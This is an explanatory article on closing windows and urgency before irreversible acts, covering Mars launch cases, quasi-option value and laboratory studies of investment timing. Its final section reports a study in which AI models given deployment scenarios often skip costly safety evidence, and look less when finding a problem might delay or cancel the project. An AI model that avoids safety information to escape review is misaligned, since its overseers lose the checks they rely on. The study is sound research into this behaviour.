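# Closing windows and deadline pressure: when urgency justifies an irreversible risk

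## What a closing window is

A closing window is a period when some act is possible or favourable, but which the people concerned believe is ending. Suppose a team has a satellite ready to launch on Friday. In the last round of tests one sensor gave a strange reading, and nobody knows why. The team can launch anyway, or it can spend a month testing and risk the rocket operator giving its place to another customer, in which case the satellite may never fly.

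Drug regulators, governments close to war and companies building AI models all face versions of this choice. Each has a reason to accept a danger that it would otherwise take time to reduce. Sometimes the reason is good, but urgency feels much the same when the reason is bad, so the only way to judge the urgency is to examine that reason.

### A missed launch to Mars

NASA faced the choice in December 2015 with InSight, a lander built to study the interior of Mars. Earth and Mars line up well for a launch for only a few weeks every 26 months, and InSight's window ran from 4 to 30 March 2016. The spacecraft reached its launch site in California on 16 December, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Suspends 2016 Launch of InSight Mission to Mars* (2015). Its main instrument, a French seismometer, needed a vacuum around its sensors, and engineers had already repaired one leak. On 21 December they cooled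 the instrument to −45 °C and it leaked again. NASA called off the launch the next day.

Those weeks in March were a closing window, and 30 March was a deadline, meaning a stated date by which someone must act.

Launching would have been irreversible, because nobody can go to Mars to make repairs. An act is irreversible if the actor cannot undo its main consequences at a cost it could bear. The definition mentions cost because every loss is irreversible in some sense, since time runs one way, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Irreversibility* (2010). His later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if what can be done is not enough. What counts as enough depends on who is paying, since a write-off that a national agency absorbs could bankrupt a small firm. Letting a window close can be irreversible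 too, so the rule "when in doubt, pick the option you can take back" doesn't settle much here, because sometimes there is no such option.

The cost of delay is what the actor loses by acting later, including the chance that the window closes meanwhile. For InSight, part of this cost was money. Dreier (2015), in *NASA's Next Mars Mission Delayed for Two Years*, expected NASA to pay for storing the spacecraft and keeping its workforce together. NASA later put the redesign and the two-year wait at $153.8 million on top of a $675 million budget, and NASA JPL's *NASA Approves 2018 Launch of Mars InSight Mission* adds that there might be fewer new missions for several years as a result. Delay also risked cancellation, since *NASA suspends March launch of InSight mission to Mars* (2015) reported that, on the day of the suspension, the agency did not know whether its budget would let the mission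 continue. That risk was part of the cost when the managers decided, even though NASA never cancelled the mission.

Residual value is what the act is still worth after the window has closed. InSight launched in 2018, and its repaired seismometer "worked flawlessly", recording some 1,319 marsquakes in four years, according to CBS News' *After 4 years on Mars, NASA's InSight lander sends one last selfie*. NASA could still get most of what it had wanted from a 2016 launch.

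### Who can move a deadline

Deadlines come from nature, a rival, a rule or the actor's own schedule. The source of a deadline determines who, if anyone, can move it.

The orbits of Earth and Mars determine when a launch window between them closes. Nobody can move that date, but the same calculation that predicts it years ahead also gives the date of the next window.

When a rival sets the deadline, the window closes on the day the rival reaches the goal first. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called a six-week delay in the company's work "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Only the rival can postpone that day, by slowing down or agreeing to, and the actor usually has to guess when it will come.

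Deadlines can also come from rules, such as contracts, laws and official orders. Whoever made a rule can change it, and the actor can often pay to be let off. When NASA's InSight Mars lander missed its launch, the agency faced a possible penalty payment to its launch provider, United Launch Alliance, according to Spaceflight Now's *InSight Mars lander escapes cancellation, aims for 2018 launch*. Authorities can also push a date back. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with approval customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Amodei has suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model for research on more capable successors, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração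 de IA* (2026). Such a law would set an earliest date instead of a latest one. If it bound every competitor, it would also loosen the deadlines they set for one another.

An actor can move its own schedule without asking anyone. In late 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when the extra work is done. That is a fair complaint about whether outsiders can check the delay, and it also accurately describes a self-imposed deadline.

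Real cases mix these sources. Russia launched Phobos-Grunt, a probe meant to bring back soil from a Martian moon, on 9 November 2011. Its engines failed to send it out of Earth orbit, and it fell back the following January. Vladimir Popovkin, the head of the Russian space agency, gave several reasons for having gone ahead. He cited the Mars window, commitments to the European Space Agency and to China, whose own Mars satellite was riding along, and the age of the project, which had begun in 1999 and had many parts near the end of their working lives. Mars Daily's *Russia was well aware of Phobos-Grunt mission risks* (2012) quotes him as saying, "We were hostages to previously made decisions." He had also said that not going would have meant admitting that Russia was running behind its rivals, according to The Moscow Times (2011).

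Only the deadline set by the planets could not be moved. Russia could have asked its partners to wait and replaced the ageing parts, at extra expense. When several deadlines fall on the same day and one is fixed, people can easily treat them all as fixed.

### The five claims inside "now or never"

Someone who says "now or never" is making five claims at once:

1. The window will close.
2. It will close by a given date.
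3. Little can be had afterwards.
4. Acting now will succeed.
5. Waiting would teach nothing useful.

A window that never closes cannot close by a given date, so the claims about the date and about what remains afterwards must be read as "if the window closes, it closes by that date" and "if the window closes, little remains afterwards." Any one of the five claims can then be false while the other four are true. We can see this by changing one fact at a time in the satellite team's case.

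Suppose the rocket operator reassigns unused places on the last day of the month, but no other customer wants this one. The team has the date right, but the window isn't closing. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, lecture notes partly about preventive war, Van Evera calls windows "common in perception, rare in reality". That is a scholar's summary judgement rather than a count, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that a window is closing before arguing about how fast.

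Now suppose another customer does want the place but will not be ready for three months. The window is closing, but the team has ample time for a month of tests. Friday was the team's own deadline, which it mistook for the operator's.

Or the place goes on Friday, as feared, but the operator sells another one in the spring for more money. Here the mistake is about residual value. Popovkin claimed that Russia would have had to throw Phobos-Grunt away if it had missed the 2011 window, at a loss of $160 million, according to Via Satellite's *Roskosmos Chief Baffled by Recent Launch Failures; Hints at Foreign Interference* (2012). He may have been right, since hardware ages and the probe might not have stayed usable through a second missed window. But the mission had already survived one delay, from 2009 to 2011, which Betts reported in *Phobos Grunt including Phobos LIFE Delayed Until 2011*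 (2009). Popovkin was also speaking after the mission failed, when he had reason to describe the alternative as worthless.

The claim that acting now will succeed is the easiest to overlook. A team may be right that its place expires on Friday, that there will never be another, and that no test on the ground could explain the strange reading, but if the sensor is dead, launching will still gain nothing. Framing the choice as "now or never" leaves out the possibility of failing now. Louis Friedman, a co-founder of the Planetary Society, which had an experiment aboard Phobos-Grunt, thought the probe had been in this position. In *Phobos-Grunt Failure Report Released* (2012), he blamed cheap parts, design shortcomings and a lack of testing, and concluded that the mission was doomed before launch. If he was right, the 2011 window was real, but a launch in it could not have succeeded.

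Finally, suppose the satellite would work if it went up on Friday, but a month of tests would show the team how to double its working life. Whether the tests are worth the risk of losing the place depends on the option value of waiting, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until you know more.

How much people learn by waiting is a question of fact, but it can be hard to answer even afterwards. For InSight the answer was clear, because a single cold test exposed the leak. For Phobos-Grunt it depends on what went wrong, which people dispute. Friedman held that proper testing might have caught the unsuitable electronic parts. Mars Daily's *Heavy Ions Killed Mars Probe* reported the official commission's finding that every unit had withstood rigorous tests on Earth and that heavy ions had corrupted the computer's program code in flight. Scientific American's *Controversy Surrounds Russia's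 Claim that Cosmic Rays Caused Mars Mission Failure* then reported serious doubt about that finding, partly because such an event was so improbable. Some doubts will also remain however long a mission waits on Earth. A second InSight instrument, designed to burrow into the ground and measure heat, got no deeper than a few inches despite two extra years of preparation, because the soil at the landing site was too clumpy.

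### Expiring chances and hurried thinking

An expiring chance is different from time pressure, which is having too little time to think about a choice. NASA's managers ran out of time to repair the seismometer before the March 2016 launch window, but they had time to think about whether to fly it. They knew the dates long beforehand and decided more than two months before the window opened. A quiz contestant with ten seconds to answer, by contrast, has little time to think but may not be about to lose a valuable chance. Time pressure can even be imaginary. *The impact of time limitation*, a study of people choosing between queues, attributes the stress to having less time than people need or think they need.

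Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) separated the effect of costly delay from the effect of limited time in a laboratory experiment. Subjects made risky choices for money, and the payoff shrank the longer they took. They decided faster when the payoff shrank faster, and made more mistakes when the experimenters cut the time available. Speed and error therefore need separate explanations, and someone who decides quickly because the prize is shrinking may be behaving sensibly. The stakes were small and nothing was irreversible, so the distinction applies to launches and wars better than the effect sizes do.

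An older study by Payne, Bettman and Luce, *When time is money*, points the same way. They used computer simulation to compare decision strategies when delay reduces the benefit of a decision. One very crude strategy did very well: choose the option that is best on the most important feature, and look at a second feature only to break a tie. Under those conditions, a more thorough method can lose more through slowness than it gains in accuracy.

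Time pressure and a closing window also have different remedies. A team can relieve time pressure by preparing, for instance by agreeing on Monday which sensor readings would stop Friday's launch, but that kind of preparation won't make the operator hold the team's place.

### Acts and announcements

Some deadlines apply only to the announcement of an act, not to the act itself. A company that has booked a stage for Friday to present a new product needs something to say that day, but it doesn't have to ship the product then. It can show the product, name a later release date and keep testing, though people inside the company may feel that the two dates are the same. A team sending a lander to Mars doesn't have this option, because the spacecraft itself has to launch before the window closes.

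Anthropic decided to delay pretraining at least five weeks before the delay made headlines. Amodei announced it in an essay on 30 November 2026, but Tech Trenches notes that the company's stock market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a decision to put off pretraining for more than a month. The delay also had several parts. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a later start to pretraining, a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a 14-day wait before the company uses a newly trained model to research future ones. A deadline for one of these need not apply to the others, so "we have to move by November" is unclear unless the speaker specifies which move.

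### Waiting too long

Delay can also be a mistake. Payne and colleagues note that people can go wrong by deciding too soon or by putting a decision off too long, and that delay can lose them the opportunity altogether. Governments are especially prone to delaying too long. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, warns of "unjustifiable delay" when a precaution costs money at once and its benefits lie far in the future. In such a case, acting urgently is safer than waiting.

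Whether a delay is useful or just procrastination depends on what people do during it. If the satellite team takes its month and runs no tests, it accepts the drawbacks of delay and gains nothing. NASA spent InSight's extra two years redesigning the part that leaked. Phobos-Grunt also got about two extra years after it missed the 2009 window, but according to Friedman it still flew without adequate testing.

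## The value of waiting before an irreversible act

Suppose the satellite team gains 100 from a launch if the satellite is sound and loses 400 if it is defective, and the strange sensor reading implies a 10% chance of a defect. Launching on Friday is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50 on average. Never launching is worth 0, so if those were the only two choices, the team should launch.

The team could instead spend a month on tests. Suppose the tests would find any defect, and the operator would certainly still have a place afterwards. Nine times in ten, the team would then launch a sound satellite and gain 100. One time in ten, it would find a defect, keep the satellite on the ground and lose nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 90, which is 40 more than the expected profit of 50 from launching on Friday.

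### Where the extra 40 comes from

Economists explained this gap in 1974 in work on land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, had in mind a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. The value of leaving the land alone is uncertain, and people learn more about it over time.

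A common way to handle such uncertainty is to replace each unknown benefit with its average and then pick the best option. Fisher (1997) writes in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that generations of benefit-cost analysts, himself included, did this. The method goes wrong when the decision-maker will know more later and can still act on it. A team that works with averages can expect 50, the best of the average outcomes, while a team that sees the test results before choosing can expect 90, the average of the best outcomes. The average of the best can never be lower than the best of the averages, which is a case of Jensen's inequality.

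Arrow and Fisher called this value of waiting "quasi-option value". They added "quasi" because economists already used "option value" for an idea that depends on people disliking risk. Waiting is worth 40 more here even to a team that cares only about averages, as long as the launch is irreversible. If the team could retrieve a defective satellite from orbit at no cost, launching on Friday would also be worth 90, and the tests would add nothing.

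### How likely closure has to be

Now let the operator sell the place to someone else during the month with probability c. If a lost place leaves the team with nothing, waiting is worth 90 × (1 − c), which beats 50 as long as c is below 44%. For any choice of this kind, the break-even chance of closure is

(W − N) / (W − R),

where N is the value of acting now, W is the value of waiting if the window stays open, and R is the value of waiting if it closes.

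| Case | N | W | R | Break-even chance of closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 90 | 0 | 44% |
| Tests find only half the defects | 50 | 70 | 0 | 29% |
| 40% of the gain survives closure | 50 | 90 | 36 | 74% |
| Chance of a defect is 1% | 95 | 99 | 0 | 4% |
| Gain from a sound launch is 200 | 140 | 180 | 0 | 22% |

The decision depends heavily on residual value. If 40% of the gain survives, the team should test even when it is more likely than not to lose its place. If more than 56% survives, R is greater than 50 and the team should test even when it is certain to lose its place. NASA's two-year wait with InSight looks like such a case. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking how far a similar action later could still bring similar benefits with similarly low harms. That question is about R,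 which people arguing about a deadline can easily overlook.

The chance of a defect matters just as much, and a hurried team may have only a rough idea of it. Suppose the chance of closure is 5%. A team that believes its defect risk is 1% will launch, but if the risk is really 10%, it gets 50 when testing would have given it 85.5. Overestimating the risk also loses value. When the chance of closure is 40%, a team that believes its defect risk is 10% will test, but if the risk is really 1%, it gets 59.4 when launching would have given it 95.

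Acting now can be the better choice even when the option value is positive. At a 60% chance of closure, waiting is worth 36 if the team runs the tests and 20 if it doesn't, so the information is worth 16, but launching on Friday is worth 50. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out that another economist, A. Myrick Freeman, had confused quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of waiting, which often is. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's original warning that an irreversible act may still be worth doing.

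Some writers instead measure how much the right to postpone adds to the value of the whole opportunity. Fisher presents the two measures as formally equivalent, and in the original example both equal 40 when the window cannot close. They differ at a 60% chance of closure, because the team would not use a right to postpone and so gains nothing from it. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, treats them as separate concepts, which seems safer when a window is closing.

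### Why good news drops out

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (a 1980 working paper, published in a journal in 1983), Ben Bernanke turned this reasoning into a rule for investors. He advises them to multiply the chance that the next period's news will reveal a mistake by the expected size of that mistake, and to commit only if the loss from delay is greater than the result. For the satellite, the result is 10% × 400 = 40, so the team should launch on Friday only if it would lose more than 40 by waiting a month.

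The gain of 100 does not appear in that product because, if the satellite is sound, the team will launch it and collect the 100 whether or not it waits. The plans turn out differently only if there is a defect. Economists call this the bad-news principle: when someone is choosing whether to wait, only the possible bad news counts. List and Haigh (2010) tested the principle on professional traders. Their paper, *Investment under Uncertainty*, gives the short algebra, in which the good outcome appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. If the satellite's gain were 1,000, launching now would be worth 860 and waiting would be worth 900, so the team would still lose 40 by hurrying.

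The good outcome cancels out only if the team can still launch next month. If the window might close, waiting could lose that outcome, so it has to be counted against delay. The team should launch now if c × 90 is more than 40, where c is the chance that the window closes. The break-even chance is therefore 44%, and doubling the gain halves it to 22%. So "the prize is too big to miss" can be a good reason to hurry, but only to the extent that waiting might lose the prize. Raising the possible gain and loss in the same proportion gives no extra reason to hurry. If the launch could gain 10,000 or lose 40,000, the break-even chance would still be 44%.

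Bernanke adds that uncertainty has no effect on the decision if it will not clear up soon, because there is no news to wait for. He also finds that in the last period when a project is available, the decision depends only on its expected value. If the team were certain to lose everything after Friday, it would again be comparing 50 with nothing, and it should launch.

Bernanke's main example shows how strong the reason to wait can be. An economy imports its energy, and the exporters form a cartel that may or may not last. Firms can build energy-intensive machines, which pay very well if the cartel collapses and badly if it survives, or energy-saving machines, which pay a middling amount either way. Both kinds earn more than idle resources, which earn nothing. Firms may still build neither for a while, because they learn more about which machine they would regret with each period the cartel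 survives. If the best payoff rises a thousandfold, the middle one a hundredfold and the worst tenfold, every machine becomes far more profitable. Yet Bernanke finds that investment today would probably drop to zero, because choosing the wrong machine would cost so much more.

### When the value keeps changing

One test can show whether the satellite is sound or defective. The value of a mine or factory project, however, changes from month to month, and information about it is never complete. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that most investment spending is largely irreversible and can be delayed. He and Avinash Dixit later wrote the standard textbook on the problem.

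Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2007), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, restate the textbook's central model before testing it on students. A project has a value V that wanders randomly, with an average growth rate α and a volatility σ. At any moment the investor can pay a fixed cost C and receive V. The best policy is to wait until V reaches a threshold and then act at once. The threshold is

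V* = β/(β − 1) × C,

where β is the positive root of

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − (ρ + λ) = 0.

Here ρ is the discount rate, which measures how much less a later payoff is worth than an immediate one, and λ is the closing rate. They add together because both reduce the value of a future payoff in the same way. After t years, discounting multiplies the payoff by e^(−ρt), and the chance that the window is still open is e^(−λt). Oprea and colleagues replace ordinary discounting with a random expiry of the opportunity and prove that a higher expiry rate lowers the threshold.

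The following thresholds assume no average growth and a discount rate of 5% a year.

| Closing rate λ, per year | Average time until closure | Threshold, volatility 0.2 | Threshold, volatility 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never closes | 1.86 × cost | 3.30 × cost |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 1.33 × cost | 1.75 × cost |
| 1 | 1 year | 1.15 × cost | 1.32 × cost |
| 12 | 1 month | 1.04 × cost | 1.08 × cost |

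Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 130 today, with a volatility of 0.2. An investor who can wait forever should wait, and so should one whose window will last five years on average. If the average is one year, the investor should act. A closing window reduces the option value but doesn't eliminate it. Even with a month left on average, the investor should still wait if the project is worth only 102. Greater uncertainty raises the option value. At a volatility of 0.4, an investor whose window will last a year on average should require about the same project value before investing as one with five years and a volatility of 0.2.

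The formula assumes that the window closes at random, at a steady rate, and that the project is worth nothing afterwards. A Mars launch window doesn't close at random, because its last day is known years ahead. With a fixed closing date, the threshold falls as the date approaches. If the project's value has no average growth, the threshold reaches the project's cost at the last moment, which is Bernanke's point about the final period. A window may also be more likely to close when the project becomes more valuable, because other people want it too. If a rival chooses when the window closes, λ is no longer a fixed number and the problem becomes a game.

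### When waiting does not pay

Waiting has option value only if the decision-maker will learn something from it, as Fisher states explicitly. If the month's tests could not detect the fault, W would equal N, the break-even would be zero, and any chance of losing the place would be a reason to go on Friday.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. Suppose the satellite will replace a failing one that warns of storms, and a month without warnings would cause more than 40 in damage. The team should then launch on Friday even if its place is perfectly safe. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes the same conflict in climate policy. The warming that happens during a delay may be irreversible, but people sometimes argue for delay because the science is improving and money spent on control cannot be recovered. An analyst has to count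 both losses, since knowing that one is permanent does not show which is larger.

The result has exceptions when people choose how much to do and care about how their benefits are spread over time. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they are very reluctant to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another. This exception does not apply to the launch example because the choice is all or nothing and the team adds up gains in money.

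Even when waiting teaches something, the gain may be small compared with other errors in the analysis. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that quasi-option value justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. The OECD adds that there is too little evidence to say whether this holds generally. For the satellite team, a better estimate of the defect rate could easily help more than a more refined theory of waiting.

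### Buying information with a partial act

Sometimes people can learn only by doing the thing they are unsure about. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and agree with Freeman that it strengthens the case for some development now. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a geological structure holds oil in commercial quantities. But they think such cases are less common than they seem. Botanists, for example, can find out whether a forest contains medicinal plants without anyone felling the trees.

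Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the extreme case in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and shows that the usual reason for caution can then disappear. The example is the release of genetically modified organisms, which is troubling because, if the organisms can spread, they may escape even a small trial.

The value of waiting therefore depends heavily on how much people have to do before they learn anything. Suppose the team has ten small satellites of the same design, each gaining 10 if the design is sound and losing 40 if it is defective, and a defect shows up only in orbit. Launching all ten on Friday is worth 50, as before. If the team launches one and sends the other nine a month later only if the first one works, the plan is worth 5 for the first satellite and 81 for the rest, or 86 in total, which is nearly as good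 as a perfect test on the ground. If a defect shows up only when five are flying together, the team has to launch five first, and the plan is worth 70.

Both figures assume that places for the later launches will still be available. If the team launches one trial satellite first, the break-even chance of closure is again 44%, because the team then faces the original choice for the remaining nine. A partial act helps only if it is small enough that its failure would be survivable and similar enough to the full act to reveal the fault.

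*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a related choice for a company deciding whether to install an AI system while the technology is improving quickly. The company can deploy now, run a pilot, or wait. If it deploys now, it pays an unrecoverable cost and starts earning income at once, but its system captures only part of any later improvement. If it waits, it sees how far the technology has come and then deploys only if that would be profitable. A pilot costs a little and earns no operating income, but staff learn to use such systems well and the company can still choose later whether to deploy.

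A pilot is worth more than waiting if, and only if, the expected increase in the value of the later choice, discounted to today, exceeds the pilot's cost. In one of Tewari's worked cases, the technology's usefulness is 1 today and is expected to reach 2.4, and a system installed now would gain a fifth of the improvement. The pilot is worth 0.726, waiting 0.160 and immediate deployment 0.016. If the installed system could gain nine-tenths of the improvement, deploying now would be the best choice, worth 0.947. Greater uncertainty about the technology, with the same average usefulness, raises the value of piloting and waiting but doesn't change the value of immediate deployment.

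Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, offers these numbers as illustrations, not estimates. Unlike the trial satellite, his pilot always raises the company's skill by a known amount and never reveals that the whole idea is a bad one. He acknowledges that experiments would have a second source of value if they could reveal this. Such a pilot would serve the purpose that Bernanke's rule describes, because it would expose a mistake while the company could still avoid most of it.

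Tewari treats competition only as a fixed cost of delay, but a closing window is easy to add to his worked case. Suppose a company that deploys now is safe, but one that has not yet deployed may be shut out before the second date. With the system that captures a fifth of the improvement, the pilot remains the best choice until the chance of being shut out slightly exceeds 80%. Immediate deployment becomes the best choice only at about 90%, because it was worth so little in this case to begin with.

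## Whether people undervalue delay

Almost nobody could mentally calculate the best time to invest, so economists have paid people to choose when to invest and compared their timing with the optimum. They have seen people invest too early more often than too late, and the money lost through bad timing is usually modest.

### An investment that can vanish

Oprea, Friedman and Anderson tested the previous section's threshold model in *Learning to wait* (2009). Sixty-nine undergraduates each played six practice rounds and then 80 rounds for money. In every round, a project's value started at its cost and then moved up or down five times a second, drifting upwards on average. Students clicked when they wanted to invest, and earned nothing if the opportunity expired first.

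Oprea and colleagues ran four treatments, which differed in the size of the moves, the drift and the closing rate. The table gives the results for a project that costs 100.

| Treatment | Size of each move | Average time to expiry | Best value to invest at | Students, first 20 rounds | Students, last 20 rounds | Students, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.55% | half a minute | 118 | 116 | 120 | 118 |
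| Medium A | 1.55% | a minute | 149 | 126 | 137 | 132 |
| Medium B | 3% | half a minute | 150 | 131 | 140 | 134 |
| High | 3% | a minute | 180 | 148 | 180 | 161 |

These averages account for the 56% of rounds in which the opportunity expired before the student invested. Leaving those rounds out would make the students look hastier than they were, because the longer someone waits, the more likely the opportunity is to expire first.

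In the Low treatment, students invested at about the optimal value. In the other three, they invested at values 11% to 12% below the optimum. By the last 20 rounds, the gap had shrunk to 7% or 8% in the Medium treatments, and the average in the High treatment had reached the optimum. The remaining gap looks larger when measured by mark-up over cost, since students in the Medium treatments were still waiting for only 75% to 80% of the optimal mark-up.

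Students lost less from this error than these gaps suggest. In Medium B, the threshold formula implies that a student who always waits for 150 has a 30% chance of reaching it before the opportunity expires, for an average payoff of 14.8. A student who settles for 134 has a 42% chance and averages 14.1, about 5% less. The same calculation gives a loss of 6% in Medium A and 2% in High. Real students lost somewhat more because they did not use the same threshold every time.

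Students also underreacted to the closing rate. The faster rate should have led them to lower the mark-up by 31 percentage points on average, but they lowered it by only 20. They underreacted to the size of the moves by a similar proportion.

### Other evidence of haste

*To Wait or Not to Wait?* (2020) concludes from the literature as a whole that people tend to invest too early. In one experiment it describes, by Yavas and Sirmans, 114 students chose when to invest and did so earlier than the theory recommends. In another, by Miller and Shapira, participants priced financial options below their theoretical value.

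Search problems raise a similar question. The best known is the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews applicants in random order, must accept or reject each one immediately, and wants to hire the best. If the list is long, the employer should reject about the first 37% and then hire the first applicant who is better than all of them. Oprea and colleagues report that in experiments on sequential search more generally, such as looking for a job, most researchers find behaviour fairly close to the optimum. When people miss the optimum, they often stop too soon.

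One proposed explanation is that stopping a little early costs subjects very little money in most search experiments, so they have little reason to correct it. Oprea and colleagues doubt that this fully explains early stopping. In their High treatment, waiting too long cost less than investing too early, yet students still invested too early at first.

### Traders who erred both ways

List and Haigh gave people a choice closer to the satellite team's, because hurrying could lead to an actual loss. Their subjects were 75 students and 55 professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade. A contract cost 10 units and later paid a high or a low amount with equal probability. Anyone who bought at once also received 3 units immediately. Anyone who waited gave up those 3 units but saw the outcome before deciding whether to buy.

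When the low amount was 1, waiting was better by 1.5 units on average. When it was 7, buying at once was better by 1.5 units, so either mistake lost the same amount on average. Students bought too soon in 17% of the choices where they should have waited, and waited in 12% of those where they should have bought. The traders made both mistakes more often, at 39% and 24%.

Some of the traders' haste came from people who bought immediately whatever the terms. On the contract where buying immediately lost money on average, 39% of traders did so, but the figure falls to 8% if we exclude those who always bought immediately. As a group, the traders still followed the bad-news principle. Their choices responded to the low payoff and not to the high one, so people can attend to the right facts and still often choose the wrong moment.

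### When people wait too long

*Social and Private Learning with Endogenous Decision Timing*, a 2009 Federal Reserve Bank of Boston working paper by Jamison, Owens and Woroch, reports the opposite error. The subjects, mostly Berkeley undergraduates, started each problem with an old technology that paid 1 token a round for eight rounds. They could switch permanently to a safe technology that paid 2 or a risky one that paid either 0 or 4, with equal chances. Before each decision, they saw a signal about the risky technology that was right two times in three.

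Among subjects working alone, 46.5% waited when they should have switched in the first round, taking the risky technology after a good signal and the safe one after a bad signal. Another signal was not useful enough to justify a further round on the old technology.

Mistakenly waiting one round lost subjects little, though. After a bad signal, switching at once was worth 16 tokens, and waiting a round and then playing perfectly was worth 15.4. After a good signal, the figures were 21.3 and 20.1. Lone subjects averaged 16.5 tokens a problem, compared with 18.7 for the best strategy, but part of that shortfall came from choosing the wrong technology. After a good signal, for example, 23% went straight to the safe one.

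Other subjects could see how many people in their group had switched. In one treatment, this was no guide to the risky technology's value, which was set separately for each person, but subjects still tended to switch sooner overall. Jamison and colleagues suggest that seeing others act pressures people to act too, even if they don't copy the choice.

People may also wait longer when they know less about how fast a window is closing. In *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity*, Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013) offered students in Tilburg a project that cost €10 and rose steadily in value from €9.80. In each round, the opportunity had either a 5% or a 10% chance of closing each second, and the students did not know which. Those who knew that the two rates were equally likely invested when the project's value reached €13.59 on average, while those who knew nothing about the odds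 waited until it reached €15.29.

This result surprised the researchers because people usually dislike gambles with unknown odds, and someone who fears the worst should assume the faster rate and invest sooner. Della Seta and colleagues suggest that this dislike, measured mostly with simple lotteries, may not carry over to decisions about timing.

Their experiment also shows how much the best moment to invest depends on a person's attitude to risk. With known odds, students invested at €13.59. That looks very hasty for someone who cared only about average earnings, who should have waited for €19.32, but it is close to the €13.94 at which someone with a moderate dislike of risk should have invested. When the possible rates were 4% and 11%, students invested at €15.68, exactly the value predicted for that moderately cautious person and about half the €30.53 that would maximise average earnings.

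Caution was reasonable here, since anyone waiting for €19.32 would usually lose the opportunity first, and each student was paid for only one of the 30 rounds. Oprea and colleagues paid for all 80 rounds, so good and bad luck could even out, and they calculate that risk aversion played at most a minor part in their results. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of a real mistake.

### Why the results differ

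Much of the disagreement between studies may arise because the best time to act differed. The lone subjects in the Boston Fed experiment should have acted in the first round, so their only possible timing mistake was to wait. In the High treatment of Oprea and colleagues, the best plan was to wait a long time, which left much more room to act too early. People who respond to the facts in the right direction but too weakly will delay when speed is best and hurry when patience is best. List and Haigh used contracts of both kinds and saw both mistakes. None of these studies was designed to test this explanation, but it fits their results better than a general tendency to rush does.

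The consequences of waiting also differ between experiments. In the experiment by Oprea and colleagues, students risked losing everything with each extra second they waited. In the technology experiment, subjects who waited kept earning a token a round and received a free signal, and the new technologies stayed available until the last round. We can't tell which of these differences matters most, because the two experiments differ in all of them at once.

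Sometimes the wait is unpleasant. In *To Wait or Not to Wait?*, subjects could invest at once for an average profit of 3, or try to buy the right to see the outcome first. With that right, the project was worth 8 in one version and 20 in another, after subtracting the price of the right. The wait in the laboratory lasted either 20 or 60 minutes. Subjects were more likely to recognise the benefit of waiting when the right was worth more or the wait was shorter. Refusing to sit in a laboratory for an hour may be sensible, even if it is an error under the option model.

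### Whether AI models look before they act

The satellite team's month of testing is a way to get information before an irreversible act. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) studied whether AI models seek such information. In each prompt, a model was in charge of deploying a system, such as an emergency triage assistant, and could look at safety evidence first or deploy at once. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing.

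Tafveez varied the chance that the evidence contained a problem (10%, 40% or 70%) and how serious such problems usually were, from a documentation slip to bias against a protected group. Looking at the evidence lost the model 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or instead might trigger a mandatory review and cancellation. With five fields of work and three ways of presenting the evidence, this made 900 scenarios, and each model was given every scenario five times.

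When the prompt offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 asked for it 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%. The severity of the likely problem made a large difference. For example, o3 asked for the report in 15% of cases when the problem was negligible and in 89% when it was serious. The probability of a problem mattered much less. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased requests by 21 percentage points for Sonnet, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 13 for o3, while Opus stayed near its maximum.

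By Bernanke's rule, evidence about a given kind of problem should be worth seven times as much when the chance of a problem is 70% as when it is 10%. The models' weak response to probability may therefore be a flaw, but nobody can calculate how often they should have looked, because the prompts did not say how often each kind of problem would cause a failure.

Charging points for evidence strongly deterred most of the models. In a follow-up with 50 selected scenarios, all four always looked at the evidence when it was free. Charging 60 points cut the rate to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3. Tafveez also checked whether models avoided evidence because finding a problem would oblige them to fix it. When evidence was free, that duty alone had little effect, though o3's rate fell to 86%. It fell to 40% when the prompt added that the project might be delayed or cancelled.

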